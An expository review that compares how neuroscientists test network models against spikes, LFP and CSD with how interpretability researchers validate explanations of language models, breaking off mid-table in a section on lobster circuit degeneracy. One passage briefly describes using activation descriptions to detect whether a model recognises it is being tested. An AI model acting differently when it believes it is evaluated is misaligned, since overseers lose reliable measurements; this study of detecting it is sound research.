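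They then divided every distance by the most unusual mouse's distance, so a model that scores 1 is as far from the typical pattern as that mouse was. Of the 44 mice, 39 scored below 0.5.

To compare firing rates, the team sorted the recorded neurons by spike shape. Fast-spiking cells, which are probably inhibitory neurons of one type, formed one population. The remaining cells, mostly excitatory, formed four more, one for each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov similarity compares how firing rates are spread across the neurons of a real and a simulated population. If 40% of the model's neurons but 65% of the recorded ones fire fewer than 5 spikes per second, the gap at that rate is 25 percentage points. The similarity is 1 minus the largest gap at any rate, so it would be 0.75 if no other gap were larger. The team calculated it for the period before the flash, the peak of the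 response (35 to 60 milliseconds after the flash began) and the sustained response (60 to 100 milliseconds). Because this measure captures little about timing within each period, they also correlated the rise and fall of the simulated and recorded rates over the first 100 milliseconds.

The pass mark also came from the mice. A version of the model failed if its score would have made it an outlier among them. This standard is sensible, but it is easier to meet when the animals differ more from each other.

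### Three versions of the model

The original model had a CSD distance of 1.84, much larger than any mouse's. It produced a strong sink in layers 5 and 6 with a source underneath, while the early sink in layer 4 and the later pattern in the upper layers were missing or too weak. Every population also fired too fast, and the rates of the layer 6 cells and the fast-spiking cells were outliers. Its developers had tuned it to responses to moving gratings, and it had never been tested against the LFP.

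Rimehaug and colleagues first corrected the firing rates. They reduced the strength of excitatory synapses onto fast-spiking cells by 30%, so these inhibitory cells fired less and all the other populations fired more. To compensate, they weakened the excitation of the other cells and strengthened their inhibition. They multiplied the weights of connections within the cortex by factors between 0.2 and 2.5 until no population was an outlier. The CSD distance fell to 1.26, which was still larger than that of the most unusual mouse.

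The simulation still lacked part of the CSD pattern. The sink in the upper layers begins at about 60 milliseconds, roughly when the higher visual areas fire most. Axons from those areas end on the upper dendrites of pyramidal cells, where excitatory input would produce the missing pattern. The team therefore added input from one higher area, the lateromedial area, using spikes recorded there during the flashes. After this and several other changes, the distance was 0.41, well within the range across the mice.

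| | Original model | Weights tuned to firing rates | Feedback and other changes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSD distance (lower is better) | 1.84 | 1.26 | 0.41 |
| Rate similarity before the flash | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Rate similarity at the peak | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Rate similarity, sustained response | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Correlation of rates over time, layer 2/3 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

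The rate similarities are averages over the five populations. In the last step, the fit to the CSD improved greatly, while the fit to the spikes became slightly worse on several measures. In layer 2/3, the correlation over time was a little lower than in the original model. All these values were still within the range found among the mice, so the firing rates alone would have given no reason to add the feedback.

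### The two-way dissociation

Changing the synaptic weights had altered the firing rates a lot and the CSD pattern much less. Rimehaug and colleagues also changed the positions of synapses without changing their strengths.

In the original model, the excitatory cells of layer 4 received excitatory synapses on both their upper and lower dendrites, within 150 or 200 micrometres of the cell body. When the team moved all of these synapses to the lower dendrites, the cells' contribution to the CSD roughly doubled and changed from two pairs of sinks and sources to a single sink at the bottom with a source at the top. The cells' firing rate stayed almost the same, probably because the synapses were about as close to the cell body as before. Moving all of the synapses to the upper dendrites changed the CSD even more, but it also lowered the firing rate. Similar experiments on cells in layers 2/3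 and 5 also changed the CSD more than the firing rates.

The team calls this a two-way dissociation because synaptic weights mainly affect firing rates and synapse positions mainly affect the current source density (CSD). In this model, spikes were therefore a weak check on synapse positions, and the CSD was a much better one.

However, Rimehaug and colleagues say that the separation is "neither perfect nor universal", and their scores support this. They describe the CSD pattern as largely unchanged after they tuned the weights. That is fair as a description of the main sinks and sources, but the tuning reduced the CSD distance from 1.84 to 1.26, about 40% of the total improvement from the first version to the last.

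If a modeller can fix the CSD without disturbing the firing rates, fitting both signals is not much harder than fitting each one separately. The team notes that models can to some extent "be optimized for firing rates and CSD independently". So the CSD adds information that the spikes lack, but a good fit to both signals is weaker evidence for the model than it would be if every change affected both.

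### How much the final fit proves

The team used the mismatch with the target CSD pattern to decide how to change the model, so the final distance of 0.41 is not a successful prediction. A held-out test would have needed a CSD pattern not used in the tuning, such as one from another stimulus. The team also ran the final model on moving gratings, and its neurons still preferred particular orientations and directions, as real neurons do. This was a useful check that the changes had not broken anything, but it tested only spikes, and the original model had already passed it.

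Rimehaug and colleagues tuned the model by trial and error. They report ranges for the factors by which they multiplied the weights, and they chose these ranges by testing what would let the model fit the data. An automatic search would have been more systematic but would have taken far too much computing time. One simulated second takes about 90 minutes on 384 processor cores, or 576 core hours. The team evaluated each version on ten flashes of 0.75 seconds each, which takes more than 4,000 core hours, and an automatic search typically needs thousands of simulations. The team expects other parameter settings to fit equally well, and presents the model as one example of a circuit that can produce both signals.

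It is also unclear how much of the last improvement came from the feedback, because the team made other changes in the same step. They weakened the general background input to the cells that received the feedback and adjusted some inhibitory connections. They also moved the excitatory synapses on layer 6 cells closer to the cell body, to weaken the sink and source in the deep layers. They chose these positions to fit the field, so the fit is weak evidence that the positions are correct.

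Further simulations help separate the causes. When the team cut the connections within the cortex and left only thalamic input, the sinks in layer 4 and in layers 5 and 6 appeared, but the later pattern in the upper layers did not. With only feedback, the upper sink appeared with its source below. When the team switched off feedback at 60 milliseconds in the final model, a sink replaced the source in layer 4, and the upper sink soon faded. Feedback clearly causes much of the late pattern in this model, but it is less certain that it does so in a real mouse. The simulation included only one of the higher areas that send axons to the primary visual cortex. It also delivered the same spike train to every cell that received feedback, and this perfect synchrony probably exaggerates feedback's share of the CSD.

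Rimehaug and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle this. If the model is right, silencing the lateromedial area about 60 milliseconds after a flash should change the CSD as it did in the simulation. A match would be much stronger evidence than the fit, because the result was not available when they tuned the model.

The most convincing result so far is that the second version's firing rates were within the range of real mice but its CSD pattern was not. Nobody had tuned that version to the CSD, so overfitting cannot explain the mismatch. This is good evidence that realistic firing rates do not guarantee a realistic field, even in a model with this much anatomical detail.

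The CSD did not reveal every simplification in the model. Koch and Buice had asked whether a model could do without active channels in the dendrites. This model never had any, and its final version still matched the CSD pattern. But with the cortical connections cut, removing the channels in the cell body greatly weakened the source in layer 4, and the sink above it disappeared or turned into a source. The dendritic channels may still affect the size of the currents, which the distance does not measure, or the tuning may have made up for their absence.

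### Weakly correlated spikes and strongly correlated fields

A second model addresses an apparent contradiction between two kinds of recording. Spike trains from pairs of cortical neurons are often very weakly correlated, with average coefficients below 0.1, but LFPs recorded at electrodes a few millimetres apart often rise and fall together. Senk, Hagen and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciliation of weak pairwise spike-train correlations and highly coherent local field potentials*, asked whether one network could produce both.

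Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose two groups each contain *N* neurons, all equally variable, and any two neurons have a correlation of ρ. If one adds up the activity in each group, the correlation between the two sums is

*N*ρ / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.01, this is 0.01 for one neuron in each group and 0.99 for 10,000, because the independent fluctuations mostly cancel while the small shared part adds up. Real neurons are less uniform than this, and their correlations depend on distance, so we need a simulation to find out how large the effect is in a piece of cortex.

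Senk and colleagues built a network of about 1.2 million point neurons and 5.5 billion synapses, representing 4 by 4 millimetres of cortex. They used the hybrid scheme, which replays the spikes into detailed cells, to calculate the LFP at 100 electrodes arranged like those of a common implant. The average correlation between spike trains was close to zero, but the correlation between LFPs was much higher. The LFP correlation fell with distance, with a decay constant of about 0.63 millimetres, and levelled off at about 0.3.

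The summed spikes of the neurons around each electrode were also correlated, but the correlation fell to zero within a short distance. The CSD estimated from the LFP had hardly any correlation beyond 1 millimetre. Since the CSD is meant to remove the effect of fields spreading through the tissue, this spread probably accounts for a good part of the LFP's correlation at longer distances. A modeller who looked only at the LFP could easily mistake that correlation for coordinated activity.

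The simulation resolves the contradiction in principle, but it agrees only roughly with real recordings. Senk and colleagues compared their results with published values instead of fitting a particular dataset. One study of anaesthetised monkeys found an LFP correlation of about 0.95 at 0.4 millimetres and 0.75 at 2.4 millimetres. Another study, in awake cats, found about 0.6 at 2 millimetres. Some of the difference between the simulation and the recordings could come from the experiments, because recordings measure voltage relative to a reference electrode, which can add a shared signal to every channel, while the simulated reference was infinitely far away.

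Some of the mismatch probably comes from the model. Its background input had a constant average rate, whereas input to real cortex rises and falls, which is partly why the simulated LFP had little power at low frequencies. The simulated LFP also had a strong oscillation at 200 to 300 hertz, which recordings from the visual cortex do not usually show. The spikes had looked realistic by most of the usual measures, so the LFP again pointed to a fault that was harder to see in the spikes.

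The model did reproduce a more specific experimental observation, that LFPs stay coordinated over longer distances at some intermediate frequencies than at lower or higher ones. In the simulation, the decay constant of the coherence (a measure of correlation at a single frequency) was 0.56 millimetres at about 16 hertz, 0.82 millimetres at about 47 hertz and 0.13 millimetres at about 203 hertz. The experiment had found the effect at higher frequencies, 60 to 150 hertz, so the match is not exact. The team had also adjusted some connection probabilities beforehand to make the network's oscillations more realistic, but they had not fitted the model to how coherence falls with distance.

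### Comparisons with optical recordings

Optical signals have played a smaller part in testing network models. Newton and colleagues used their simulated dye images mainly to find out what dye imaging can show. This helps researchers interpret real images, but it examines the imaging method more than it tests whether the simulated network is right.

Senk and colleagues activated a small disc of thalamic neurons in their model, measured how fast the response spread across the simulated cortex, and compared the speed with results from dye imaging. For plausible conduction speeds and delays, the wave mostly travelled at 0.2 to 0.6 millimetres per millisecond. Dye imaging of visual cortex has given an average of 0.28 in cats, and in monkeys a range of 0.1 to 0.25 in one study and a median of 0.57 in another. The simulated speeds are similar to these values, but the measurements vary so much that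 a fairly inaccurate model could match them too. Senk and colleagues also calculated the simulated speed directly from spikes, whereas a stricter comparison would first have converted the simulated activity into a dye signal.

*Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging and electrophysiology* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) shows why that step matters. The researchers compared electrode recordings and calcium imaging from the visual cortex of awake mice that saw the same stimuli. A larger share of neurons responded in the electrode recordings, but the responses in the imaging data were more selective. The researchers then used a forward model to predict calcium signals from the electrode spikes, which removed part of the disagreement. The difference in the share of responsive neurons shrank only when they also excluded neurons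 with contaminated recordings or very few events.

This study shows that two instruments can give different results for the same brain area. For this reason alone, a correct model could appear to fail if a modeller compares its simulated spikes directly with calcium imaging. The study did not include a simulated network, so its result cannot support any particular model of the cortex.

### Two signals from a whole-brain model

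*A multi-frequency whole-brain neural mass model with homeostatic feedback inhibition* (Coronel-Oliveros, Lehue and colleagues, 2026) fits a much coarser model to EEG and fMRI. The model divides the brain into 90 regions, and its units are neural masses, which represent the average activity of large populations of neurons. It has no individual neurons, so it can't be compared with single-cell spikes or used to study where on a dendrite a synapse should go.

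The team used simultaneous EEG and fMRI recordings from 71 people, awake and asleep. They tested 1,681 combinations of two simulation parameters, the strength of the connections between regions and each region's target average firing rate. For each combination, they compared the correlations in activity between pairs of regions with those in the fMRI recordings. Many quite different combinations fitted about equally well. When the team also required a good match to the relative strength of three EEG rhythms, only a few combinations remained.

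A second signal can therefore narrow down a model's parameters considerably. The fit was still modest, with correlations between simulated and recorded fMRI patterns of only 0.45 for wakefulness and 0.38 for deep sleep. The comparison also covered only one model, so it identifies the best settings for that model but not whether a different mechanism would fit better.

### A larger model with fewer kinds of signal

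A larger and more detailed model is not necessarily compared with more kinds of measurement. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, describe a model of eight regions of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. It has 13.2 billion synapses and 4.2 million multicompartment neurons, about 80 times as many detailed neurons as the mouse model.

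Their method of setting parameters is stricter than the mouse study's. Once they had fitted a synapse's strength to measurements of individual connections, they did not change it to make the network behave better. To fit the network's activity, they adjusted only ten parameters, nine for the strength of input from the rest of the brain to different populations and one for how noisy that input is. Rimehaug and colleagues, in contrast, had multiplied many of their synaptic weights by factors as low as 0.2 or as high as 2.5. A good fit is more informative when there are fewer ways to adjust the network.

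Isbister and colleagues compared the model with five published experiments, two of which they used for calibration. One of the two measured spontaneous firing and each layer's response when an experimenter moves a whisker. The other measured responses when an animal touches something with its whiskers. Of 72 parameter combinations, 21 gave acceptable timing for the responses to whisker movement. Electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons and so overestimate the average firing rate. To allow for this, the team aimed for spontaneous firing at the same fraction of the recorded rate in every population, and tried fractions from 10% to 100%. This is a reasonable way to deal with the bias, but the comparison therefore tested the balance between populations and not the overall level of activity.

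The three remaining experiments were more demanding. In one, experimenters had used light to silence pyramidal cells in layer 4, which weakened the membrane voltage response of layer 2/3 cells to whisker movement. The simulation reproduced this weakening. Isbister and colleagues then cut only the simulated connections from layer 4 to layer 2/3, which is not possible in an animal. The result was almost the same, which suggests that the effect comes through these direct connections. In another experiment, activating one type of inhibitory cell changed how neurons respond to visual contrast. The model reproduced the main changes, but a second type of inhibitory cell in the model lacked the contrast tuning that the original study had found. The last experiment tested how inhibitory cells respond to changes in the rate or synchrony of their input. The original had used brain slices, while the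 simulation imitated conditions in a living brain, so the team expected differences and treated their results partly as predictions.

These comparisons covered firing rates, response timing, membrane voltages and the effects of switching particular cells off or on. None used the LFP, the CSD or an optical signal. The model can produce an EEG, but the paper leaves that to a separate study. Switching cells off or on is a strong test, and the mouse study had no equivalent for its feedback. But these interventions do not replace the LFP as a check on where synapses are.

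Isbister and colleagues also built a second version of the wiring, based on recent electron microscopy, in which some inhibitory cells connect closer to the cell bodies of their targets and others connect mainly to inhibitory cells. After they recalibrated the input from the rest of the brain, the network reached the same target rates for spontaneous firing as before, so those rates could not show which wiring was better. Responses to whisker movement did differ. In the second version, they were stronger in layer 2/3 and had longer delays in every layer. The LFP might separate the two versions further, since the mouse study found it very sensitive to where synapses are. However, that study moved excitatory synapses, while this one mostly rearranged inhibitory ones.

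Tests of one spiking network against several kinds of signal still seem uncommon. Senk and colleagues believed in 2018 that theirs was the first layered model to account for both spikes and population signals over several square millimetres at realistic density. Five years later, Rimehaug and colleagues wrote that even the systematic use of quantitative measures was "still relatively uncommon" for detailed models of this size. Limited computing power is one obstacle. Missing data is another, because a modeller needs good recordings of each signal from the same area under the same conditions. The mouse study was possible in large part because the Allen Institute's survey provided such recordings of spikes and LFPs.

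## What interpretability studies measure when they check an explanation

Interpretability researchers have enough recordings, but the comparison with neuroscience started from the premise that they check only whether an explanation preserves a network's outputs.

To test this premise, we can ask, for each method, where researchers intervene and where they measure the result. In activation patching, for example, they intervene inside the network but usually measure the result at the output.

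### Running a circuit without the rest of the network

The most direct check on a circuit is to run it without the rest of the network and count how often the answer changes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether interpretability can single out one explanation, defines the circuit error as

error = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ 1[*S*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S*(*x*) is the circuit's answer to input *x*, and *g*(*x*) is the whole network's answer. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. A circuit that agrees with the network on 92 of 100 inputs has an error of 0.08. A finer version uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the circuit and the network assign to every possible answer and is zero if those probabilities are identical.

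Other studies compare only average task scores, which is a weaker test. Suppose the network and the circuit each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but fail on different ones. Their scores are identical, but they disagree on 40 questions, so the circuit error is 0.40. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore checks whether circuits also reproduce the network's mistakes. A circuit that answers correctly where the network is wrong may contain a real part of the computation, but it leaves out whatever made the network choose the wrong answer.

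A circuit can't run alone, because its components need input from the rest of the network. Researchers usually keep the other components in place but ablate or patch their activations, so the circuit runs under artificial conditions. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes two circuits, one of which better reproduced the intact network's behaviour on new inputs. The other got the higher faithfulness score because it was less disrupted by the replaced activations. The paper also found that this problem can distort the results of algorithms that search for circuits. An output score can therefore be higher for the wrong circuit even when the researcher only wants to explain outputs.

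### Necessary and sufficient components

Ablation and activation patching measure how much a set of components *S* contributes to a behaviour:

effect = *M*(intact network) − *M*(network with *S* replaced)

*M* is a number calculated from the output, such as the difference between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's score. Path patching uses the same formula but replaces only what one component sends to another, so it can test a single connection.

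Barez and colleagues turn these effects into two scores. Necessity is the share of *M* that disappears when the researcher replaces the circuit. Sufficiency is the share that remains when the researcher replaces everything else. If *M* is 4 in the intact network, 1 without the circuit and 3 with only the circuit, both scores are 0.75. Such scores are typical, since most circuits explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, according to their survey. The rest may come from redundant pathways or from components that handle unusual inputs.

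Neither score measures what the components compute. For example, ablating the induction head could show that it is necessary for predicting C after A B C A B, but not how the head finds C.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Causal scrubbing tests such details by making replacements that should not matter if the explanation is right. According to the explanation of the induction circuit, the first head's output at the position of C is useful only because it records that B came before C. A researcher could take the same head's output at C from the sequence D B C A B, where B also comes before C, and insert it into the original run. The prediction of C should hardly change. If it gets much worse, the original output contained something else that the network used.

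A full test makes many such replacements throughout the network and measures how much the output changes. Causal scrubbing is informative only if the explanation is specific about what the network ignores, because a vague explanation may permit few replacements. If a researcher claims that every detail of every activation matters, nothing can be replaced, and the explanation passes perfectly without explaining anything.

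Interchange interventions instead make replacements that should change the answer in a predictable way. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it first adds the first two and then adds the third. The researcher also needs an alignment map to locate the intermediate sum in the network. The researcher runs the network on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, and a source input, 4 + 5 + 6. In the proposed algorithm, replacing the base's intermediate sum of 3 with the source's 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then makes the matching replacement in the network. If the network also outputs 12, this pair counts as a success.

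Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successes over *n* pairs:

IIA = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*N*(*b*; *a* ← *a*(*s*)) = *A*(*b*; *v* ← *v*(*s*))]

*N* is the network and *A* is the proposed algorithm. Both process the base input *b*, but the network's activation *a* and the algorithm's variable *v* are set to the values they have on the source input *s*. The score ranges from 0 to 1. If there are only two possible answers and they are equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5.

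*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used this score to study how the language model Alpaca decides whether a number lies between two limits. The highest IIA at any layer and position was 0.86 for an algorithm with one variable for each limit. When the researchers repeated the test on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca had answered incorrectly, IIA fell, but its pattern across layers and positions remained similar. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer, which task accuracy alone could not have revealed.

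Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) tests outputs strictly, because each intervention has to produce a particular answer, but it does not compare the network's other activations with anything in the algorithm. Researchers also often fit the alignment map to the network, and if the map is flexible enough, a high score can come from the fitting.

### Rebuilding the activations

A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that researchers train to describe a language model's activations. A single unit of a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and approximates each set of activations by adding up a few of them. Researchers then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

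The usual score is the unexplained variance:

unexplained variance = average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h* is the list of activations at one place in the network, *ĥ* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and *h̄* is the average of *h* over all inputs. The error is 0 if the reconstruction is perfect and 1 if the autoencoder always outputs the average. This check uses the network's internal activations and not its outputs.

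But the reconstruction score does not depend on the labels. If someone shuffled them, so that the feature for French text had the label "legal terms", the reconstruction would be just as good. A feature can also help to rebuild an activation without being a unit that the network uses in its computation, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

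Researchers can also put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how well it still predicts text, but this is again an output score. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, found this test harder to pass than reconstruction. It used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate the calculations of some of a network's layers. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model had a normalised reconstruction error of only about 11.5%. Yet when it replaced the original calculations, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of the test prompts, all of which the original model had got right but was not very confident about. Small errors had built up from layer to layer, so a low average error inside the network did not guarantee the same answer.

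### Predicting when a neuron is active

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) developed a way to check the labels. They studied the units, or neurons, of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They gave GPT-4 pieces of text together with one neuron's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation, such as "years between 2000 and 2003". GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

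GPT-4's prediction plays much the same role here as a forward model does in neuroscience. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, the team explained all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers later applied a similar approach to sparse autoencoder features.

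*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active on only 64% of the sentences generated to fit their explanations. When the researchers searched for text that did activate a neuron, its explanation covered only 50% of that text. Within this group, explanations with higher original scores did not do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

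The original score can miss a wrong explanation because of how its test texts were chosen. It used ten excerpts for each neuron, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the explanation is "2000 and 2001". The score can reveal the mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation will almost always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing test texts on which the explanation might fail.

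Even a perfect prediction of a neuron's activation would not show what the neuron does in the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might help the network start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. Both explanations predict the same activations but different effects on the rest of the network. Bills and colleagues ran some ablation experiments, but their main score did not test such effects. When Huang and colleagues swapped neurons' activations between inputs, they found no evidence that the neurons had the causal roles the explanations implied.

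### Predicting changes in later features

Ameisen and colleagues both intervened and measured inside the network. They used their transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features affect each other and the output on one prompt. To make the graphs more accurate, they added the transcoders' reconstruction errors as constants. They also held the attention patterns fixed, which determine how the network moves information between positions in the text. The resulting model, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt.

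The construction guarantees an unchanged output, so that result is no evidence for the graph. To test whether the two models work the same way, the team had to change something and check whether both responded alike.

They first calculated how strongly each feature should influence every later one. An arrow in the graph represents a direct influence. For indirect influences, the team ignored the signs of the arrows, scaled those leading into each feature so that they added up to 1, and then added up all the paths:

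influence = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

*A* is a table of the direct influences between features, *A*² contains the influences through one intermediate feature, and higher powers contain the influences through more. If feature 1 supplies half of feature 2's input, and feature 2 supplies 40% of feature 3's input, then feature 1's influence on feature 3 along this path is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

On 20 prompts, the team ablated each feature in turn and recorded how much the later features changed. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and actual change was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects in the right order. This is fairly good evidence that the graphs capture real dependencies. But the measure ignores the direction of the effects, so a graph could still score well if it showed excitation as inhibition.

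Ameisen and colleagues note that, with fixed attention patterns, the experiment is almost certain to confirm direct influences between features, so some of the 0.72 may come from predictions that had little chance of failing. A better test is whether a change in one feature reaches another through an intermediate feature.

In a broader test, the team made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on all activations in later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore seem more reliable for nearby effects than for long chains, although the team's experiments on particular mechanisms often succeeded over longer distances.

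Those experiments usually measured the model's output. In one, the prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph showed a "Texas" feature before the answer "Austin". When researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That change was a specific prediction that could easily have failed. In many such experiments, however, Ameisen and colleagues had to set features well beyond their normal range to change the answer. They suspect that a single feature captures only part of the mechanism.

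### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in ordinary English instead of using a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two modified copies of the language model being explained. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one position and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activations from this description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original activations.

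The reported measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the fraction left unexplained. Before the main training, the verbalizer learns to write readable descriptions from another model's summaries of text, which gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. The main training then raises it to 0.6–0.8, so the descriptions contain a lot of information about the activations.

The descriptions have also been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

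But many of the descriptions contain false statements, such as quotations that are not in the text. When the researchers deleted individual claims, the reconstruction worsened more on average for true claims than for false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The share of false claims stayed about the same during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

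Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is a problem with the test itself. A description only has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it, and it can do that without explaining what the activation does. In their example, a description states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second could be false or missing without lowering the score.

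An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* strongly supports this argument. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from ordinary descriptions of the text and the other from descriptions meant to be false. After training, their FVEs were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68, but by the researchers' measure, 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims about the text were implausible.

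| | Started from ordinary descriptions | Started from false descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before the main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

With ordinary descriptions, the claims even became less plausible as the reconstruction improved. One possible reason is that nearly all the descriptions quoted the last words of the text correctly, and these words seem to carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which covers these words, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

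The experiment used a small model and little training data. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 produced more accurate descriptions. The text supported 64% of its claims about general themes and 24% of its claims about details. However, its FVE was only 0.61, so here too better reconstruction did not come with more accurate descriptions.

Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but claims about what the model is doing are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld propose testing those with interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already done this with a poem that the model was about to end with "rabbit". In the description of the model's activations, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model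 changed its rhyme accordingly in about half of the attempts. This is good evidence that the activation affects the choice of rhyme, but it comes from the model's output, and the reconstruction score could not have provided it.

Even an intervention may not settle some claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. When they made the test prompts more realistic, descriptions of this recognition tended to become less common, as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that the same would happen if the activations only reflected how artificial the prompts looked.

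*Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a variation that describes how activations change between two layers. Describing the change is closer to explaining a computation, but a false description could still produce a good reconstruction.

### How far the premise is true

Researchers who study circuits intervene inside the network, but they usually judge the result by the network's output. Of the 15 scores in Barez and colleagues' survey, nine depend on the network's output, and only one, the unexplained variance, compares an explanation with activations.

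Sparse autoencoders, neuron explanations and natural language autoencoders all have to match a network's activations, and researchers were already testing neuron explanations this way in 2023, so the field as a whole does not check explanations only against outputs. The main weakness in 2026 is that researchers test different kinds of explanation in different ways. A circuit usually has to preserve outputs and a dictionary of features has to rebuild activations, whereas the model of mouse visual cortex had to match both spikes and the current source density (CSD). Attribution graphs come closest to this standard, because Ameisen and colleagues compared the same transcoders with the network's outputs, its activations and its responses to interventions.

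| Method | Place of intervention | Observable scored | What a pass leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit error | Everything outside the circuit | Final answers | Whether the circuit works the same way in the intact network |
| Ablation and activation patching | Selected components or connections | Change in an output score | What the components compute |
| Causal scrubbing | Activations that should be interchangeable | How well the output survives | Whether a more specific explanation would also pass |
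| Interchange intervention accuracy | Activations matched to a variable | Final answers after each swap | Whether another algorithm or alignment map would do as well |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstruction | None | Activations at one place | Whether the labels are right and the network uses the features |
| Activation prediction | None | One neuron's or feature's activation | What the neuron or feature does to the rest of the network |
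| Attribution graph perturbation | One feature at a time | Changes in later features | The direction of the effects and how attention patterns arise |
| Natural language autoencoder | None | Activations rebuilt from text | Whether the description is true |

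## Different mechanisms that give the same results

Most of the studies described so far tested a single model or explanation. A pass means less if many other candidates would also have passed, and the only way to find out is to look for them. Some researchers have tried every candidate in a system small enough to allow it. Others have programmed a search to avoid the solutions it has already found.

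### Degeneracy and identifiability

If we know only that *x* + *y* = 5, infinitely many pairs of numbers fit. If we also learn that *x* − *y* = 1, only *x* = 3 and *y* = 2 remain. Learning instead that 2*x* + 2*y* = 10 would not help, because every pair that fits the first equation also fits this one.

Fitting a brain model is similar, with more unknowns. The parameters θ (synapse strengths, for instance) lead to a predicted measurement *f*(θ), and the settings that fit a recording *y* form the set

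*S* = {θ : *f*(θ) ≈ *y*}

The model is degenerate for this measurement if *S* contains clearly different settings, and its parameters are identifiable if *S* contains only one setting. A second measurement can remove settings from *S* but can't add any.

Degeneracy is likely whenever a model has more parameters than the recording has independent features. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* argues this for small nerve circuits and adds that a disturbance can expose differences between circuits that look identical. In a rhythmic network, for example, injecting current can shift the timing of the cells and so reveal how strongly they are connected.

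In neuroscience, the candidate explanations are often different circuits that do the same job, and each may be correct for a different animal. Interpretability researchers usually study a single network with known weights, and their candidates are different accounts of how that one network works. These can all be correct only if they describe different parts of the network, or the same part in different terms.

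### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

The pyloric circuit is a small group of neurons that controls stomach muscles in lobsters and crabs. Its cells fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order, and in lobsters the cycle repeats about every 1.5 seconds. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) reduced the circuit to three model neurons connected by seven inhibitory synapses: a pacemaker and two followers called LP and PY.

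Prinz and colleagues used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all with realistic activity. Four of the synapses could each have one of five strengths, and the three synapses onto PY could each have one of six. The strengths ranged from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough to almost fix the receiving cell's voltage. The team simulated all 5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

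| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
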